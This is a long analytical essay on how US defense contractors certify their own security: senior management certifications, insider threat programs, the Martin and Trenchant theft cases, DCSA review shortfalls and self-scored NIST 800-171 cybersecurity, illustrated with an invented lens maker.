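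The drawback of invalidation is its severity. If Alder Street were barred from bidding on new classified contracts because its president signed carelessly, some of its 22 employees might lose their jobs and the Army's night sight might be delayed. Officials who know this will probably reserve invalidation for serious cases, and contractors can reasonably expect them to.

Losing their own clearance may be the more credible threat to an SMO. The government's guidelines for personal clearances treat deliberate false statements to security officials as a reason to doubt someone's trustworthiness. An SMO who lost their clearance could not keep the post. The company could appoint a replacement and keep working, so the penalty would fall mostly on the person who lied. The loss would be especially painful for an owner-manager, who would have to give someone else ultimate authority over the facility.

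### Whether a signature changes anything

The case for requiring a signature is that it gives the FSO a claim on the SMO's time. FSOs compete for money with managers who bring in contracts. Once a year, the FSO can bring the SMO a list of faults and point out that the SMO has to certify that the faults have been corrected. The SMO will find it harder to postpone a request for a new alarm when they must also sign the certification. The rule against delegation helps, because the SMO can't pass the certification to a deputy with no budget.

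The signature can also become a formality. A busy chief executive may receive four prepared sentences, ask whether everything is in order, and agree. An executive who fears prosecution may even prefer a short briefing, since knowing of a fault increases their liability. The executive may also have the FSO sign an internal statement first, which moves the risk to an employee who can't authorize the repairs. The duty to remain fully informed and the False Claims Act's standard of recklessness make ignorance less attractive, but only if the SMO believes someone may check.

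The certification's effect probably depends a good deal on what the FSO shows the SMO. An SMO who receives the full report, including the faults that remain open, has to decide what to do about each open fault before signing, while one who receives only the four statements has almost nothing to decide. The regulation requires the company to write the report and the SMO to stay informed, but it does not require the SMO to sign the report. Adding that signature would take almost no effort and would make it much harder for an SMO to claim later not to have been told about a fault.

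## The insider threat program and its limits

A self-inspection is good at finding careless mistakes, such as an unsigned drawing or an unchanged safe combination, but someone who steals secrets will try to leave nothing for the inspector to find. Cleared companies must therefore also run an insider threat program to notice people who might misuse their access. GAO describes the program's purpose as reducing the chance that an insider will harm national security, "wittingly or unwittingly", so it covers an engineer tricked by a foreign agent as well as one who sells drawings for money.

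Paragraph (d) of the eCFR text requires each contractor to "gather, integrate, and report" relevant and available information that points to a potential or actual insider threat. Integrating means combining facts that different people in the company hold and that may each look harmless alone. The word "available" probably limits the duty to what the company already has or can lawfully get, so an employer does not have to investigate its employees' private lives.

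### How the duty reached contractors

The duty to run an insider threat program first applied to government agencies. In 2010, WikiLeaks published a vast number of US military and diplomatic documents that Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, had copied from classified networks. In October 2011, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which directed agencies that use classified networks to set up programs to detect and prevent insider threats. National minimum standards, issued in November 2012, required each agency to appoint a senior official, monitor users on classified networks, train its employees, and give program staff access to the records they needed.

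Change 2 to the contractors' manual extended these requirements to contractors in May 2016. Before then, having such a program was only good practice for a contractor (National Law Review, 2016). The accompanying guidance required contractors to have a written program by November 30, 2016 (Crowell & Moring, *Department of Defense Adds New Requirements*). Existing cleared employees had until May 31, 2017 to complete awareness training (Steptoe, *Cleared Contractors Should Note Insider Threat Training Deadline*).

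The 2016 duties went well beyond training. Holland & Knight's *DSS Issues NISPOM Revisions Requiring Cleared Contractors to Create Inside Threat Programs* (2016) lists a system for spotting patterns of negligence with classified information and monitoring of users' activity on classified computers. Contractors also had to report signs of an insider threat that fell under any of the government's 13 guidelines for deciding personal clearances, which cover matters such as debt, drug use and foreign influence. Squire Patton Boggs' *Facility Security Clearance Holders* (2016) also lists a duty to report on individual employees' culpability.

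However, contractors could meet the first deadline, in November, by submitting a plan for a program that did not yet work. *NISPOM's New Insider Threat Program Is an Opportunity to Establish Competitive Edge* (2016), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, advised them to do more than submit this minimum plan, so that they could advertise full compliance before their rivals.

### The 2026 letter

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) restated the requirements on May 20, 2026, in *Industrial Security Letter* ISL 2026-01. The agency also told contractors that it would assess their compliance and that their annual self-inspections must cover the insider threat program.

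| Subject | What DCSA asks for | What an inspector can readily check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Written procedures to deter and detect threats | Whether the document exists and fits the company |
| Program official (ITPSO) | A US citizen employee, cleared to the facility's level, with authority to manage the program | The name on the list of key management personnel |
| Corporate family | If one official serves several cleared companies, a separate appointment at each and a plan for DCSA | The appointments and the plan |
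| Reporting | Gathering, integrating and reporting relevant signs | Past reports, but not signs that everyone missed |
| Program staff | One-time specialized training | Certificates |
| All cleared employees | Awareness training before access to classified information, then every year | Certificates and their dates |

An FSO who is not also the ITPSO must still be an integral member of the program team. Companies may write their own training courses or use DCSA's. DCSA's curriculum for program staff covers protecting assets, responding to threats, checking records, and privacy and civil liberties. Officials appointed before July 1, 2025 need only prove that they completed an older course or an equivalent one from their company.

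DCSA states that the letter lacks the force and effect of law and only clarifies existing requirements, so it would have to rely on the regulation if a contractor disputed the need for a written plan. The paragraph DCSA cites tells the ITPSO to establish and execute a program, but it mentions a plan only for corporate families. A contractor outside a corporate family could object that it doesn't need one. The objection would probably fail, because the regulation also requires contractors to follow the agency's guidance on insider threats and to write procedures when the agency decides they are necessary.

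The letter's table of minimum standards has no row on monitoring users. The omission does not remove a duty that exists elsewhere, and DCSA's self-inspection handbook still covers the weekly analysis of audit records. But a small company that treats the letter as a complete checklist could neglect user monitoring, the measure most likely to catch somebody copying files.

### One signal at Alder Street Optics

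The invented lens maker has nine cleared employees, and its office manager is both FSO and ITPSO. Suppose a cleared designer starts staying late and asks a colleague for drawings from a project he does not work on. The colleague knows from her annual training that she should tell the office manager, but she likes the designer and waits two weeks. Coworkers are often the only people who see signs like these, and their reluctance to report a friend can keep the company from looking into them.

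The office manager then gathers what the company has on the designer. The sheet on the safe shows who opened it and when. The engineer who manages the classified computer gives her its audit records. Payroll has a court order to withhold part of the designer's wages for a debt. He has also reported a foreign trip, as the government requires of cleared employees. Each fact has an innocent explanation, since deadlines keep people late and plenty of honest people have debts, but together they justify asking him some questions.

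The regulation does not specify how many signs are enough or who must agree. A large contractor might bring the case to a team of security, legal, personnel and computer staff. At Alder Street, the office manager decides, perhaps after talking to the president, who hired the designer and plays golf with him.

She must still report some things to the government, whatever the president thinks. The manual requires a company to report adverse information about cleared employees, though not rumor or innuendo. A serious debt would count, since financial trouble is one of the 13 grounds for doubting someone's fitness for a clearance. The company must report possible espionage to both the FBI and DCSA. It doesn't need proof to report either. The government, not the employer, then decides whether the designer keeps his clearance.

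If investigators ask, the company must hand over his personnel file and its security, cybersecurity and human resources records about him. The same paragraph gives the company no matching right to see the government's files. Officials could know of a worrying foreign contact while the office manager knew only about his debt.

Privacy law limits what she may use. Under general employment law, an employer must keep employees' medical records confidential and in separate files, and needs an employee's written permission to get his credit report from a reporting agency. If the designer had disclosed treatment for depression when he asked for leave, she generally could not add that to her file on the drawings. In a large company, different people can hold the two files. At Alder Street she keeps both, so she has to disregard medical information she already knows when she works on the file about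 the drawings.

Another practical reason for restraint is that deliberate thieves are very rare. Suppose that one cleared employee in 10,000 is stealing secrets, and that a program flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of honest people. Among 10,000 employees, it would probably flag the thief and about 100 honest people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be guilty. If the program treated every flag as an accusation, employees would soon stop reporting one another.

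### What a self-inspection can find out about the program

Because every self-inspection must cover the insider threat program, the office manager at Alder Street would inspect her own work. She could confirm within an hour that the plan exists, that DCSA's system lists her as the ITPSO, and that all nine cleared employees have a current training certificate. The designer could be taking drawings home even if all of this were in order and the president's certificate were truthful.

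Detection is harder to inspect, particularly in a small company, because an absence of cases is weak evidence that the program works. If one cleared employee in 10,000 began stealing each year, a company with nine cleared employees would expect a case about once every 1,100 years, so its log would almost certainly be empty whether or not the program could catch anyone.

A company could test its program directly. With the president's permission, the office manager could copy a harmless file from the classified computer to a disc late one evening, without telling the engineer, and see whether he notices the copy in the audit records. She could also count the days before anyone acted on each of the last few concerns that employees raised. The regulation's requirement of "sufficient scope, depth, and frequency" might cover such tests, but neither the regulation nor the 2026 letter specifically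 requires them. A company that certifies its self-inspection after checking only documents therefore has a good argument that it has followed the rules.

### Harold Martin and the limits of one employer's view

Harold Martin worked for at least seven private companies between December 1993 and August 2016, according to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. The companies assigned him to a series of government agencies, and he held clearances up to Top Secret with access to specially restricted intelligence. Starting in the late 1990s, he took classified papers and digital files from secure locations and kept them in his house and car. The Washington Examiner's *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to nine years in prison for stealing secret documents* (2019) reported that he worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, a large consulting firm, when he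 was arrested.

He pleaded guilty to one count of willfully retaining national defense information, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2019), and received nine years in prison. Officials never found proof that he had shared the material with anyone, Reuters reported in *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019).

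Police raided Martin's home three months before the contractors' deadline, so the case is not a test of the contractors' programs. It is a slightly better test of the agencies' programs, because the 2011 order had applied to agencies for almost five years, although many were slow to build what it required. Martin had been trained on his duty to protect classified material and admitted knowing that he was not allowed to take it home, so yearly training would have taught him nothing new, though it might have made a colleague more willing to raise concerns.

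The case also shows how the signs of a theft can be spread across several organizations. A contractor's employee who works at a government site follows the host agency's security procedures, and the agency normally has the door records and computer logs. The employer knows about the employee's pay, conduct and complaints. Each of Martin's seven employers had at most a few years of this information. Booz Allen could have inspected its own program thoroughly and found no trace of papers he had taken from an agency while working for another company. Only the government could have assembled a record of his whole career, and it would have needed each employer to report what it saw.

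Martin's case also did not start with a routine check, as far as public accounts show. He came under suspicion as the possible source for the Shadow Brokers, a group that had published information about the National Security Agency's hacking methods.

### Peter Williams, who oversaw the search for himself

Martin was one of many thousands of contractor employees, but Peter Williams ran the business he stole from. That business, Trenchant, is a subsidiary of the defense company L3Harris and develops tools for breaking into computers and phones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025). In the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, an FBI official called Williams's employer a cleared defense contractor. Over three years, Williams stole eight components of these tools, which the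 company meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies, and sold them to a Russian broker.

*The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, from the security newsletter Zero Day, reconstructs the events from court papers. Williams first contacted the broker in April 2022, using a false name. He became general manager in October 2024, the same month the FBI warned Trenchant that some of its products had reached a foreign broker. The company opened an internal inquiry and put Williams in charge of the person conducting it.

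Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports that that inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected to the internet from a device that was supposed to stay offline. In early 2025 Williams told a developer by video call that the company was suspending him. The company later fired the developer, who denied taking anything. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while a subordinate was blamed for Williams's own conduct.

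Williams signed another contract with the broker in June 2025, for $500,000, and sent the code days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft. He told them the most likely method was for someone with access to the secure network to copy files to a phone or an external drive, which was how he had done it. Agents confronted him with the evidence in August, and he confessed. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, which put his employer's loss at $35 million. Neither Trenchant nor L3Harris was accused of wrongdoing in the criminal case, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison*.

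Williams showed some of the usual signs, but his rank made them easier to miss. The government treats unexplained wealth as a warning sign, and he spent about $1.3 million on luxuries while he was stealing. But he also earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant in those years, so an expensive car would not have looked odd. He had "super user" access to the secure network and could see its activity and logs, so audit records could have exposed him only if someone else reviewed them.

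Williams was probably not Trenchant's SMO, so the evidence does not show that he certified his own honesty. The Justice Department did not identify him as the SMO when it announced his plea and sentence. He was an Australian in the United States on a work visa, and the regulation reserves the post for US citizens except in exceptional circumstances. Someone else probably signed the annual certificate, if Trenchant's offices needed one, and could have done so honestly.

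The case exposes a weakness in the reporting chain. Under the regulation, the SMO appoints the ITPSO, often a subordinate who depends on that manager for a budget and a job. An ITPSO who suspects the boss can go directly to DCSA or the FBI, and any employee can use the government's hotlines, but doing either takes some courage. A corporate-family program could help, since an official at the parent company can question a subsidiary's general manager without working for him, but that official will know less about the staff at each site. A simpler precaution would be to bar anyone with access to the stolen material, however senior, from overseeing the inquiry into its theft.

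Such a rule would be useful outside defense work as well. Nickolas Sharp, an employee of a New York technology company, stole gigabytes of its data in December 2020 and then tried to extort a ransom from it while purportedly helping it deal with the breach, according to the Justice Department's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. Nothing in that case shows that the company was a cleared contractor, but it made the same mistake as Trenchant by involving the thief in its response to the theft.

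Williams's tools may also have fallen outside the program. His lawyer told the court that they were unclassified commercial products, and prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets. Crowell & Moring read the 2016 rules as covering harm to a contractor or its information only where that harm affects the duty to protect classified information. A contractor could therefore have a compliant program that does not cover its most valuable unclassified product. An AI developer's commercial model weights would usually be in the same position.

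### The cases that nobody publishes

Defenders of these programs can fairly object that Martin and Williams are a biased sample. When a program works, the result may be a quiet conversation, a lost clearance or a resignation, which employers have good legal reasons not to announce. An employee who thinks about stealing and decides against it leaves no record. The public mostly hears about thefts that lasted long enough to end in a prosecution, so these two cases are very weak evidence of how often the programs fail.

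I accept that much of the argument, but the same silence would protect a program that achieved nothing.

 They need some positive evidence of their own.

The available counts mostly measure effort or accidents. GAO reported that contractors' staff completed 338,136 NISP-related courses in fiscal year 2025, but that figure does not measure whether they noticed anything afterwards. DCSA also documented 815 security violations that were open at some point that year. Contractors reported most of them themselves, which is some evidence that companies will report their own mistakes. But most of the violations were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. Spills are usually accidents, and an employee who reports one has much less to lose than a thief would. The total also does not identify how many violations insider threat programs uncovered.

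In a 2015 review of the Defense Department's own insider threat programs, GAO found that all six components it studied had begun to implement the national minimum standards, but only three had worked out what normal activity on their systems looked like. Without that baseline, unusual behavior is hard to recognize. The finding is old and concerns government bodies rather than contractors, but it fits the pattern in the 2026 letter, where appointments and training are much easier to demonstrate than detection.

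DCSA could test the defenders' claim without naming anyone. It already receives contractors' reports of adverse information, so it could publish how many began with an insider threat program, how many led the government to withdraw a clearance, and how long the company had known about the first sign before reporting. It could also count how often the first warning came from outside the company, as it did at Trenchant.

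## How far the government checks the certificates

DCSA checks what contractors certify mainly through security reviews, in which officials examine a facility's whole security program and give it one of five ratings, from superior to unsatisfactory. The self-inspection is a small part of each review, and the average facility now goes more than two and a half years between reviews.

### What a review can test

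An industrial security representative, the DCSA official who deals with a facility from year to year, usually conducts the review. If the company processes classified information on its own computers, an information systems specialist also takes part. One representative can review a small facility with nothing classified on site in a day, according to GAO, while a large plant needs a team and more time. DCSA does some reviews remotely.

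Because a company must keep its self-inspection reports until the next review, the representative can ask for all of them and compare them with the certificates. If the SMO certified an inspection for a year that has no report, the certificate is probably false. The certificate's other statements take more work to test. The representative can ask a director what the company told her about the last self-inspection, or open a safe to see whether the company has made a promised repair.

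Suppose a representative visits Alder Street Optics, the invented lens maker, in November 2028, 32 months after it received its clearance. The office manager gives him self-inspection reports from January 2027 and January 2028. He picks his own sample of drawings, talks to the receptionist and checks the training records, and finds that three cleared employees missed their yearly security briefing in 2027. The January 2028 report does not mention this. The office manager may have overlooked the gap or left it out deliberately, and the report would look the same either way. If the employees had instead missed a briefing in the summer of 2028, no self-inspection could have caught it yet.

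The president's certificate is still true, and would have been even if the report had left out the unchanged safe combination. The representative can therefore show that the self-inspection was poor, but not that the certificate was false. DCSA would cite the company for the missed briefings and set a deadline for fixing them.

In spring 2025 GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional employees. In six groups, participants said that an inadequate self-inspection usually meant the facility had other problems. Several used the phrase "pencil whipped" for a checklist filled in without doing the work. One recalled reports that found no faults at facilities so large and complex that this was impossible, and another blamed poor self-inspections on inexperienced staff as well as box-ticking. GAO counted a theme for a group if a single participant raised it, so "six groups" could mean as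 few as six people. The count could also understate the problem, because not every group discussed every subject.

### How often the inspectors come

Defense Department policy calls for a review every 12 months at facilities allowed to hold classified material and at those under foreign ownership or influence that the government has agreed to manage. Reviews at all other facilities are due every 18 months. DCSA may schedule a review earlier or later depending on risk.

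| Fiscal year | Reviews completed | Average interval implied for 12,500 facilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | Not meaningful |
| 2022 | 2,775 | 4.5 years |
| 2023 | 3,618 | 3.5 years |
| 2024 | 4,692 | 2.7 years |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 2.7 years |

DCSA attributed the low counts in 2021 and 2022 to the pandemic, when it monitored contractors remotely instead. The intervals in the table were calculated by simple division, assuming that the number of facilities stayed the same and no facility had two reviews in a year.

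In fiscal 2023 DCSA was responsible for 12,519 facilities, a third on the 12-month schedule and the rest on the 18-month one. It calculated that 9,611 reviews were due that year and completed 38 percent of that number, consistent with GAO's headline figure of less than 40 percent. If about as many reviews were due in 2025, DCSA completed 48 percent.

In a June 2023 memorandum, DCSA gave the Pentagon a lower figure, saying it had the resources to oversee only about 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry as required. The two percentages are compatible because not every facility was due for a review. The 3,618 reviews that year were 38 percent of those due but covered 29 percent of all facilities.

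At the 2025 rate, a facility can expect a review about every 32 months, about twice the average of just under 16 months that the official schedule would produce. By the time an inspector arrives, a typical company should have two or three self-inspection reports that no official has read.

Few facilities will wait exactly the average time, because DCSA gives some reviews priority. Headquarters issues yearly guidance on which reviews to speed up or defer, and a computer model called Safeguard scores each facility on 17 indicators of risk. Participants in ten of the focus groups said they gave priority to facilities working on critical technologies. The 2024 guidance also listed as key risks facilities cleared to the Secret level that had gone more than three years without a review, and facilities under foreign influence that had gone more than 18 months. If DCSA had instead reviewed every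 facility on the 12-month schedule in 2025, it would have had about 460 reviews left for some 8,350 others, enough to reach each of them once in 18 years.

Alder Street holds Secret drawings, so policy calls for a government review every year. But unless its lenses counted as a critical technology, the guidance would not list the delay as a key risk until the wait for a review passed three years. The office manager and the president could complete two rounds of inspection and certification before anyone from the government checked either round.

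### The center for low-risk facilities

Facilities that keep nothing classified on site are the obvious ones to visit less. In 2019 DCSA set up the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center to oversee many of them, so that regional staff could concentrate on complicated sites. The center oversees about 5,000 facilities, 40 percent of the program, and in June 2025 it had a staff of 11 government employees and 47 contractors.

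Participants in all 12 focus groups criticized the center. They complained that it had too few staff and gave companies slow or formulaic answers, and one said that every facility from the center's portfolio that their office examined was "a mess". These regional employees may be judging from an unrepresentative sample, because the center sends them alerts about facilities that look troubled and they may rarely see the ones that run well. But the center's own managers also told GAO that it was understaffed and that they found it hard to measure whether its work made any difference.

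The center conducted about 100 remote reviews in fiscal 2025. A task force it manages is supposed to complete between 800 and 1,200 in fiscal 2026, with eight more employees on loan from the regions. Even at that pace, reviewing 5,000 facilities would take four to six years. A remote reviewer can read the self-inspection report and interview the SMO by video, which may be enough at a consultancy with five cleared employees and no safe. But participants in eight of the focus groups described in-person visits as critical for finding breaches.

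### Why there are not more reviews

The June 2023 memorandum offered the Pentagon three levels of investment. DCSA recommended the highest, which would have added 436 field staff and managers over several years to an industrial security field force of 294. In September 2025, officials in the Pentagon's intelligence and security office said they had adopted none of the options. They told GAO that the memorandum did not tie the request closely enough to policy requirements and that they lacked the data to act.

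Spending on industrial security rose from $102.8 million in 2023 to $163.2 million in 2025, partly to develop a replacement for the agency's outdated records system. The field force grew to 329 people, only ten more than in 2021.

DCSA completed 30 percent more reviews in 2024 than in 2023 with about the same number of field staff. Some of the increase is probably recovery from the pandemic. DCSA may also have made its reviews shorter or done more of them remotely, in which case the increase would overstate how much more checking it did. Checking self-inspection certificates would be likely to suffer, because comparing two or three years of reports with the actual state of a facility takes time, and a reviewer in a hurry could easily skip it.

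Federal funding lapsed in October 2025, at the start of the present fiscal year. At the end of that month, DCSA (2025) told security officers that it would begin processing background investigations and facility clearances for companies supporting excepted activities, which continue during a shutdown. The notice concerned clearances, not reviews, but a lapse that long may well have delayed reviews too.

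### What reviews find

Problems with self-inspections were the third most common deficiency that DCSA found in fiscal 2025, even though every contractor has known about the duty since 2016 and DCSA supplies a free checklist for it. A facility that skimps on its self-inspection is likely to have other faults it doesn't know about.

At the end of September 2025, DCSA was tracking 1,032 open vulnerabilities at contractors. The largest category, with 231, was procedures, which includes faults in how contractors review themselves and run their insider threat programs. Another 204 concerned training and briefings, and 162 concerned decisions about who may see classified information. DCSA had found 78 percent of the total within the previous 90 days, although one vulnerability had been open for more than 1,000 days.

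That total counts only vulnerabilities that companies had not yet fixed on one date, so it understates what reviews find over a year. It included 310 vulnerabilities that were no more than 30 days old, and DCSA completes about 386 reviews in an average month. If September was an average month, reviewers found at least about 0.8 vulnerabilities per review, and probably more, since companies will have fixed some within days.

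Contractors reported most of the year's 815 security violations themselves, which reflects better on their honesty. Nearly 60 percent of the violations were data spills, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* (2026). DCSA had closed 576 of the violations by the end of September, after an average of 67 days.

The data cannot support the conclusion that companies report accidents but leave their weaknesses for the government to find. A company must report a spill, but if it finds and fixes a weakness through self-inspection, it only has to record it in its own report. DCSA's count of vulnerabilities therefore leaves out the weaknesses that companies find and fix themselves. Nobody publishes the number of weaknesses that companies find, so we can't calculate what share they catch.

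### More faults with every year of delay

Delays in DCSA's reviews provide evidence about how well self-inspections work. DCSA officials told GAO that they have found 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is delayed. Participants in ten focus groups also said that long gaps between reviews led to more faults.

Contractors must inspect themselves every year, whether or not the government reviews them. If they found and fixed every fault, the number of faults at a facility would depend on how long ago the company last inspected itself, and a late government review would find no more than one done on time. A count that rises with each year of delay suggests that contractors are missing some faults or leaving them unfixed.

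As a simple model, suppose that four new faults appear at a facility each year, a government review clears every fault, and each self-inspection clears a fixed share of the faults present. The table compares the number of faults waiting for the inspector under this model with the number there would be if the officials' factor compounded every year.

| Assumption | 1 year since last review | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
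|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each self-inspection clears every fault it could find | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each self-inspection clears half | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Self-inspections clear nothing | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Officials' low factor (1.5), multiplying every year | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Officials' high factor (2.5), multiplying every year | 4 | 10 | 25 | 62.5 |

In the model, if self-inspections clear a share *s* of the faults, one year's delay multiplies the number of faults by 2 − *s*. The low end of the officials' range fits companies clearing half of their own faults, which is a tolerable result for an inspection by the person who runs the program. A factor of two would mean that self-inspections achieved nothing. A factor above two would mean that faults were arriving faster as time passed, because even useless self-inspections could not raise it beyond two. That could happen if the security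 officer left and nobody competent took over. One focus group participant described a very good program that collapsed within a year because the security staff changed.

It is also unclear whether the factor multiplies every year. Officials said that risk compounds over time, which is a looser claim than a 2.5-fold increase each year, and the table's high row soon gives absurd results for a company the size of Alder Street. The phrase "1.5 times more" is ambiguous too, since it can mean 1.5 or 2.5 times as many. The model assumes 1.5.

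There are other reasons why late reviews might find more faults:

- DCSA chooses which facilities wait. If small companies with part-time security officers wait longest, they may have more faults because of who runs security there, and would have had them after one year too. The bias could also run the other way, because large sites with a lot of classified material have more that can go wrong and get earlier visits.
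- The rules and methods changed during the longest gaps. A facility that DCSA reviewed in 2019 and again in 2022 had to meet a new federal regulation on the second visit. The agency had also spent much of the interval monitoring contractors remotely, and one participant recalled finding a great many neglected tasks, such as software updates, once visits resumed.
- DCSA had a reason to stress the harm from delay, because it was asking for more inspectors.

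The figure could still be right, since it fits what field staff describe and any security program will probably decline without outside review. But GAO attributes the range to officials and gives no counts, dates or number of facilities, so nobody outside the agency can check it. The figure is decent evidence that annual self-inspection does not replace government review, but it is not a reliable measure of the shortfall.

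DCSA could settle much of this with records it already has or can request. It could publish the average number of vulnerabilities by months since the last review, counting only in-person visits and separating facilities that hold classified material from those that don't. Better still, its representatives could record whether each vulnerability they found was already in one of the company's own reports. Within a year, DCSA would know how often certified self-inspections find the vulnerabilities that government inspectors find.

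### Nearly everybody passes

Over 99 percent of DCSA's ratings are satisfactory or better. At that rate, 4,634 reviews would produce fewer than 50 marginal or unsatisfactory ratings.

This may be good news. DCSA screens companies before clearing them, and their business depends on staying cleared, so most should run acceptable programs. Companies also usually know about a visit in advance and have good reason to prepare for it.

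The ratings are much weaker evidence that the certificates are reliable. A facility can have vulnerabilities and still be rated satisfactory or better, and DCSA's standard procedure gives such a facility 15 days to show what it has done about them. If reviewers found about 0.8 faults per review and passed more than 99 percent of facilities, many facilities must have passed with faults. Some of those faults may have been failures of the self-inspection itself, the third most common deficiency. An SMO could certify a careless self-inspection, and the facility could still be rated satisfactory after a reviewer cited it.

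A rating that almost everyone receives also does little to separate good programs from mediocre ones. The two grades above satisfactory may be useful to a customer, but the distinction between passing and failing matters more for judging whether an SMO's signature can be trusted, and hardly any contractors fail.

Inspectors' reluctance to fail a company may explain part of the result. DCSA must do a formal follow-up review within 30 days of an unsatisfactory rating and within 120 days of a marginal one, which is extra work for an agency that already misses half of its reviews. The consequences for the company can also be severe. An inspector who thinks the faults can be fixed has good reasons to rate the program satisfactory and insist on the repairs. That may well be better for security at the facility, but it weakens the ratings as a deterrent.

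An average facility has about a 37 percent chance of a review in a given year, and under 1 percent of reviews end in a rating below satisfactory. Its chance of such a rating is therefore less than one in 250 a year. A really negligent company faces a higher risk, particularly if an employee complains or a spill brings DCSA in early. But an SMO deciding how much time to spend on the self-inspection before signing is unlikely to worry much about the rating.

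### Approving one's own storage rooms

The government is meanwhile letting contractors make more decisions themselves. Since January 2026, for example, they have been able to approve their own open storage areas. According to ISOO, industry's representative on physical security announced that change to the program's advisory committee and complained that facility accreditation still takes 12 to 18 months while the administration wants faster production.

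A storage room is better suited to self-approval than most parts of a security program because an inspector can still check the walls, door and alarm later. Poor construction leaves evidence that a missed briefing or an unread audit log does not.

The main drawback of self-approval is that outside inspection comes later. When an official has to approve a room first, a defective one stays empty. Under self-approval, the first outside inspection may come at the next security review, so at the average interval between reviews, a defective room could hold classified material for more than two years. DCSA could reduce that risk at little expense by visiting a random sample of newly approved rooms within a few months and publishing how many failed.

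### "NISP 2.0" and the review schedule

The industry members' plan for a modernized program, "NISP 2.0", may take this further. In March 2026, their policy working group promised recommendations by around July. The group said it would use artificial intelligence to review the whole program, with human experts verifying the results. According to the minutes, industry's spokesperson described protecting national security as a mission that government and industry share, with mutual accountability and trust. Companies have a legitimate complaint about delays and inconsistent rules, and they know the program's daily workings better than anyone. But they would also face fewer inspections if the government decided to trust them more.

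DCSA is running a pilot, Operation Torch, that would give contractor personnel more of the tasks in a security review. These are probably support staff whom DCSA hires, not employees of the company under review, though GAO does not say so explicitly. If the pilot works, DCSA could read far more self-inspection reports without waiting for the Pentagon to fund new government posts. DCSA planned to assess the pilot in the summer of 2026.

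The most important change may be to the review schedule. The Defense Department accepted a recommendation to decide what to do about DCSA's staff shortage, and in August 2026 it supplied a plan with a deadline of September 2027. So far it has merged two industrial security organizations under one layer of management and moved some DCSA employees into industrial security work, according to GAO. It still has to write a plan for handling the risk and put new review timelines in its manual. Officials had earlier mentioned longer intervals between reviews for facilities without classified material, and giving the military departments more of the work.

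Longer intervals could be sensible, since a schedule is more useful if DCSA meets it. They would also raise the coverage rate without any additional reviews. Based on 2023 proportions, moving facilities on an 18-month schedule to 36 months would cut the number of reviews due each year from about 9,700 to about 7,000, and the 4,634 reviews of 2025 would count as 67 percent coverage instead of 48. The certificates from those facilities would get no more scrutiny than they do now.

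## Self-scored cybersecurity among defense contractors

DCSA falls well short of its inspection schedule but still reviews more than a third of cleared facilities a year. The Defense Department checks far fewer of the companies that hold its controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as a part specification that is sensitive but not secret. It has mostly relied on those companies' own statements about their security, and since 2020 it has also collected a score that they calculate themselves. In 2019 the department announced a program that would replace self-attestation with outside assessment. It suspended the main part of that program in July 2026, four months before that part was due to start.

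### The clause and its 110 requirements

Defense contracts that involve CUI contain a clause from the department's purchasing rules, DFARS 252.204-7012. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* explains that the clause generally requires "adequate security" on the contractor's computer systems. In practice the contractor must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These include limiting access to authorized users, monitoring systems and responding to incidents. The contractor must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass these duties on to subcontractors that handle the information.

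The department has imposed the 110 requirements since 2016. At first, a company simply represented that it met them when it bid for a contract. It also had to write a system security plan describing how it met each requirement or intended to, and a plan of action for those it had not met. The NIST publication set no deadline for finishing that work, so a company could hold a contract for years with requirements still unmet.

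The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule behind the present system, states that since November 30, 2020, contractors have had to post an assessment score in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System, by the time they win a contract. The score can be up to three years old. Prime contractors must confirm that their subcontractors have one on file.

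The 2020 rule recognized three grades of assessment. In a basic assessment, the contractor evaluates itself. In a medium one, government staff study the contractor's security plan, and in a high one, they verify that its security measures work. The department formally rated its confidence in basic scores as "low" because contractors had generated them.

### How a company scores itself

A company starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it has not met. It loses five for a gap that could let an attacker do serious damage to the network or steal CUI, three for a gap with a more confined effect, and one for a minor gap. The deductions can total 313, so the lowest possible score is −203. Only two requirements, which cover encryption and multifactor authentication, allow partial credit.

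Suppose the Army also sends Alder Street Optics, the invented lens maker, some unclassified specifications that count as CUI. The company keeps them on its ordinary office network, separate from the classified computer. The office manager works through the 110 requirements and finds five that she can't honestly mark as met.

| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Staff in the office log in with only a password, though remote users and administrators need a second proof of identity | 3 |
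| The software that encrypts the specifications lacks federal validation | 3 |
| Nobody scans the network for known vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Employees may plug in any USB drive | 5 |
| The company has never tested its plan for responding to an incident | 1 |

She subtracts 17 points and files a score of 93. A more generous scorer might count the antivirus software as vulnerability scanning, and an email asking staff not to use their own USB drives as control over those drives, and file 103. The department would see only the total and a few details, such as the date by which the company expects to reach 110, so it could not tell which scorer had been stricter.

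The total score also doesn't show how serious a company's gaps are. A company that scores 90 may lack four important protections or 20 minor ones. A company without a system security plan can't calculate a valid score, because it scores itself against that plan.

### What outside checks have found
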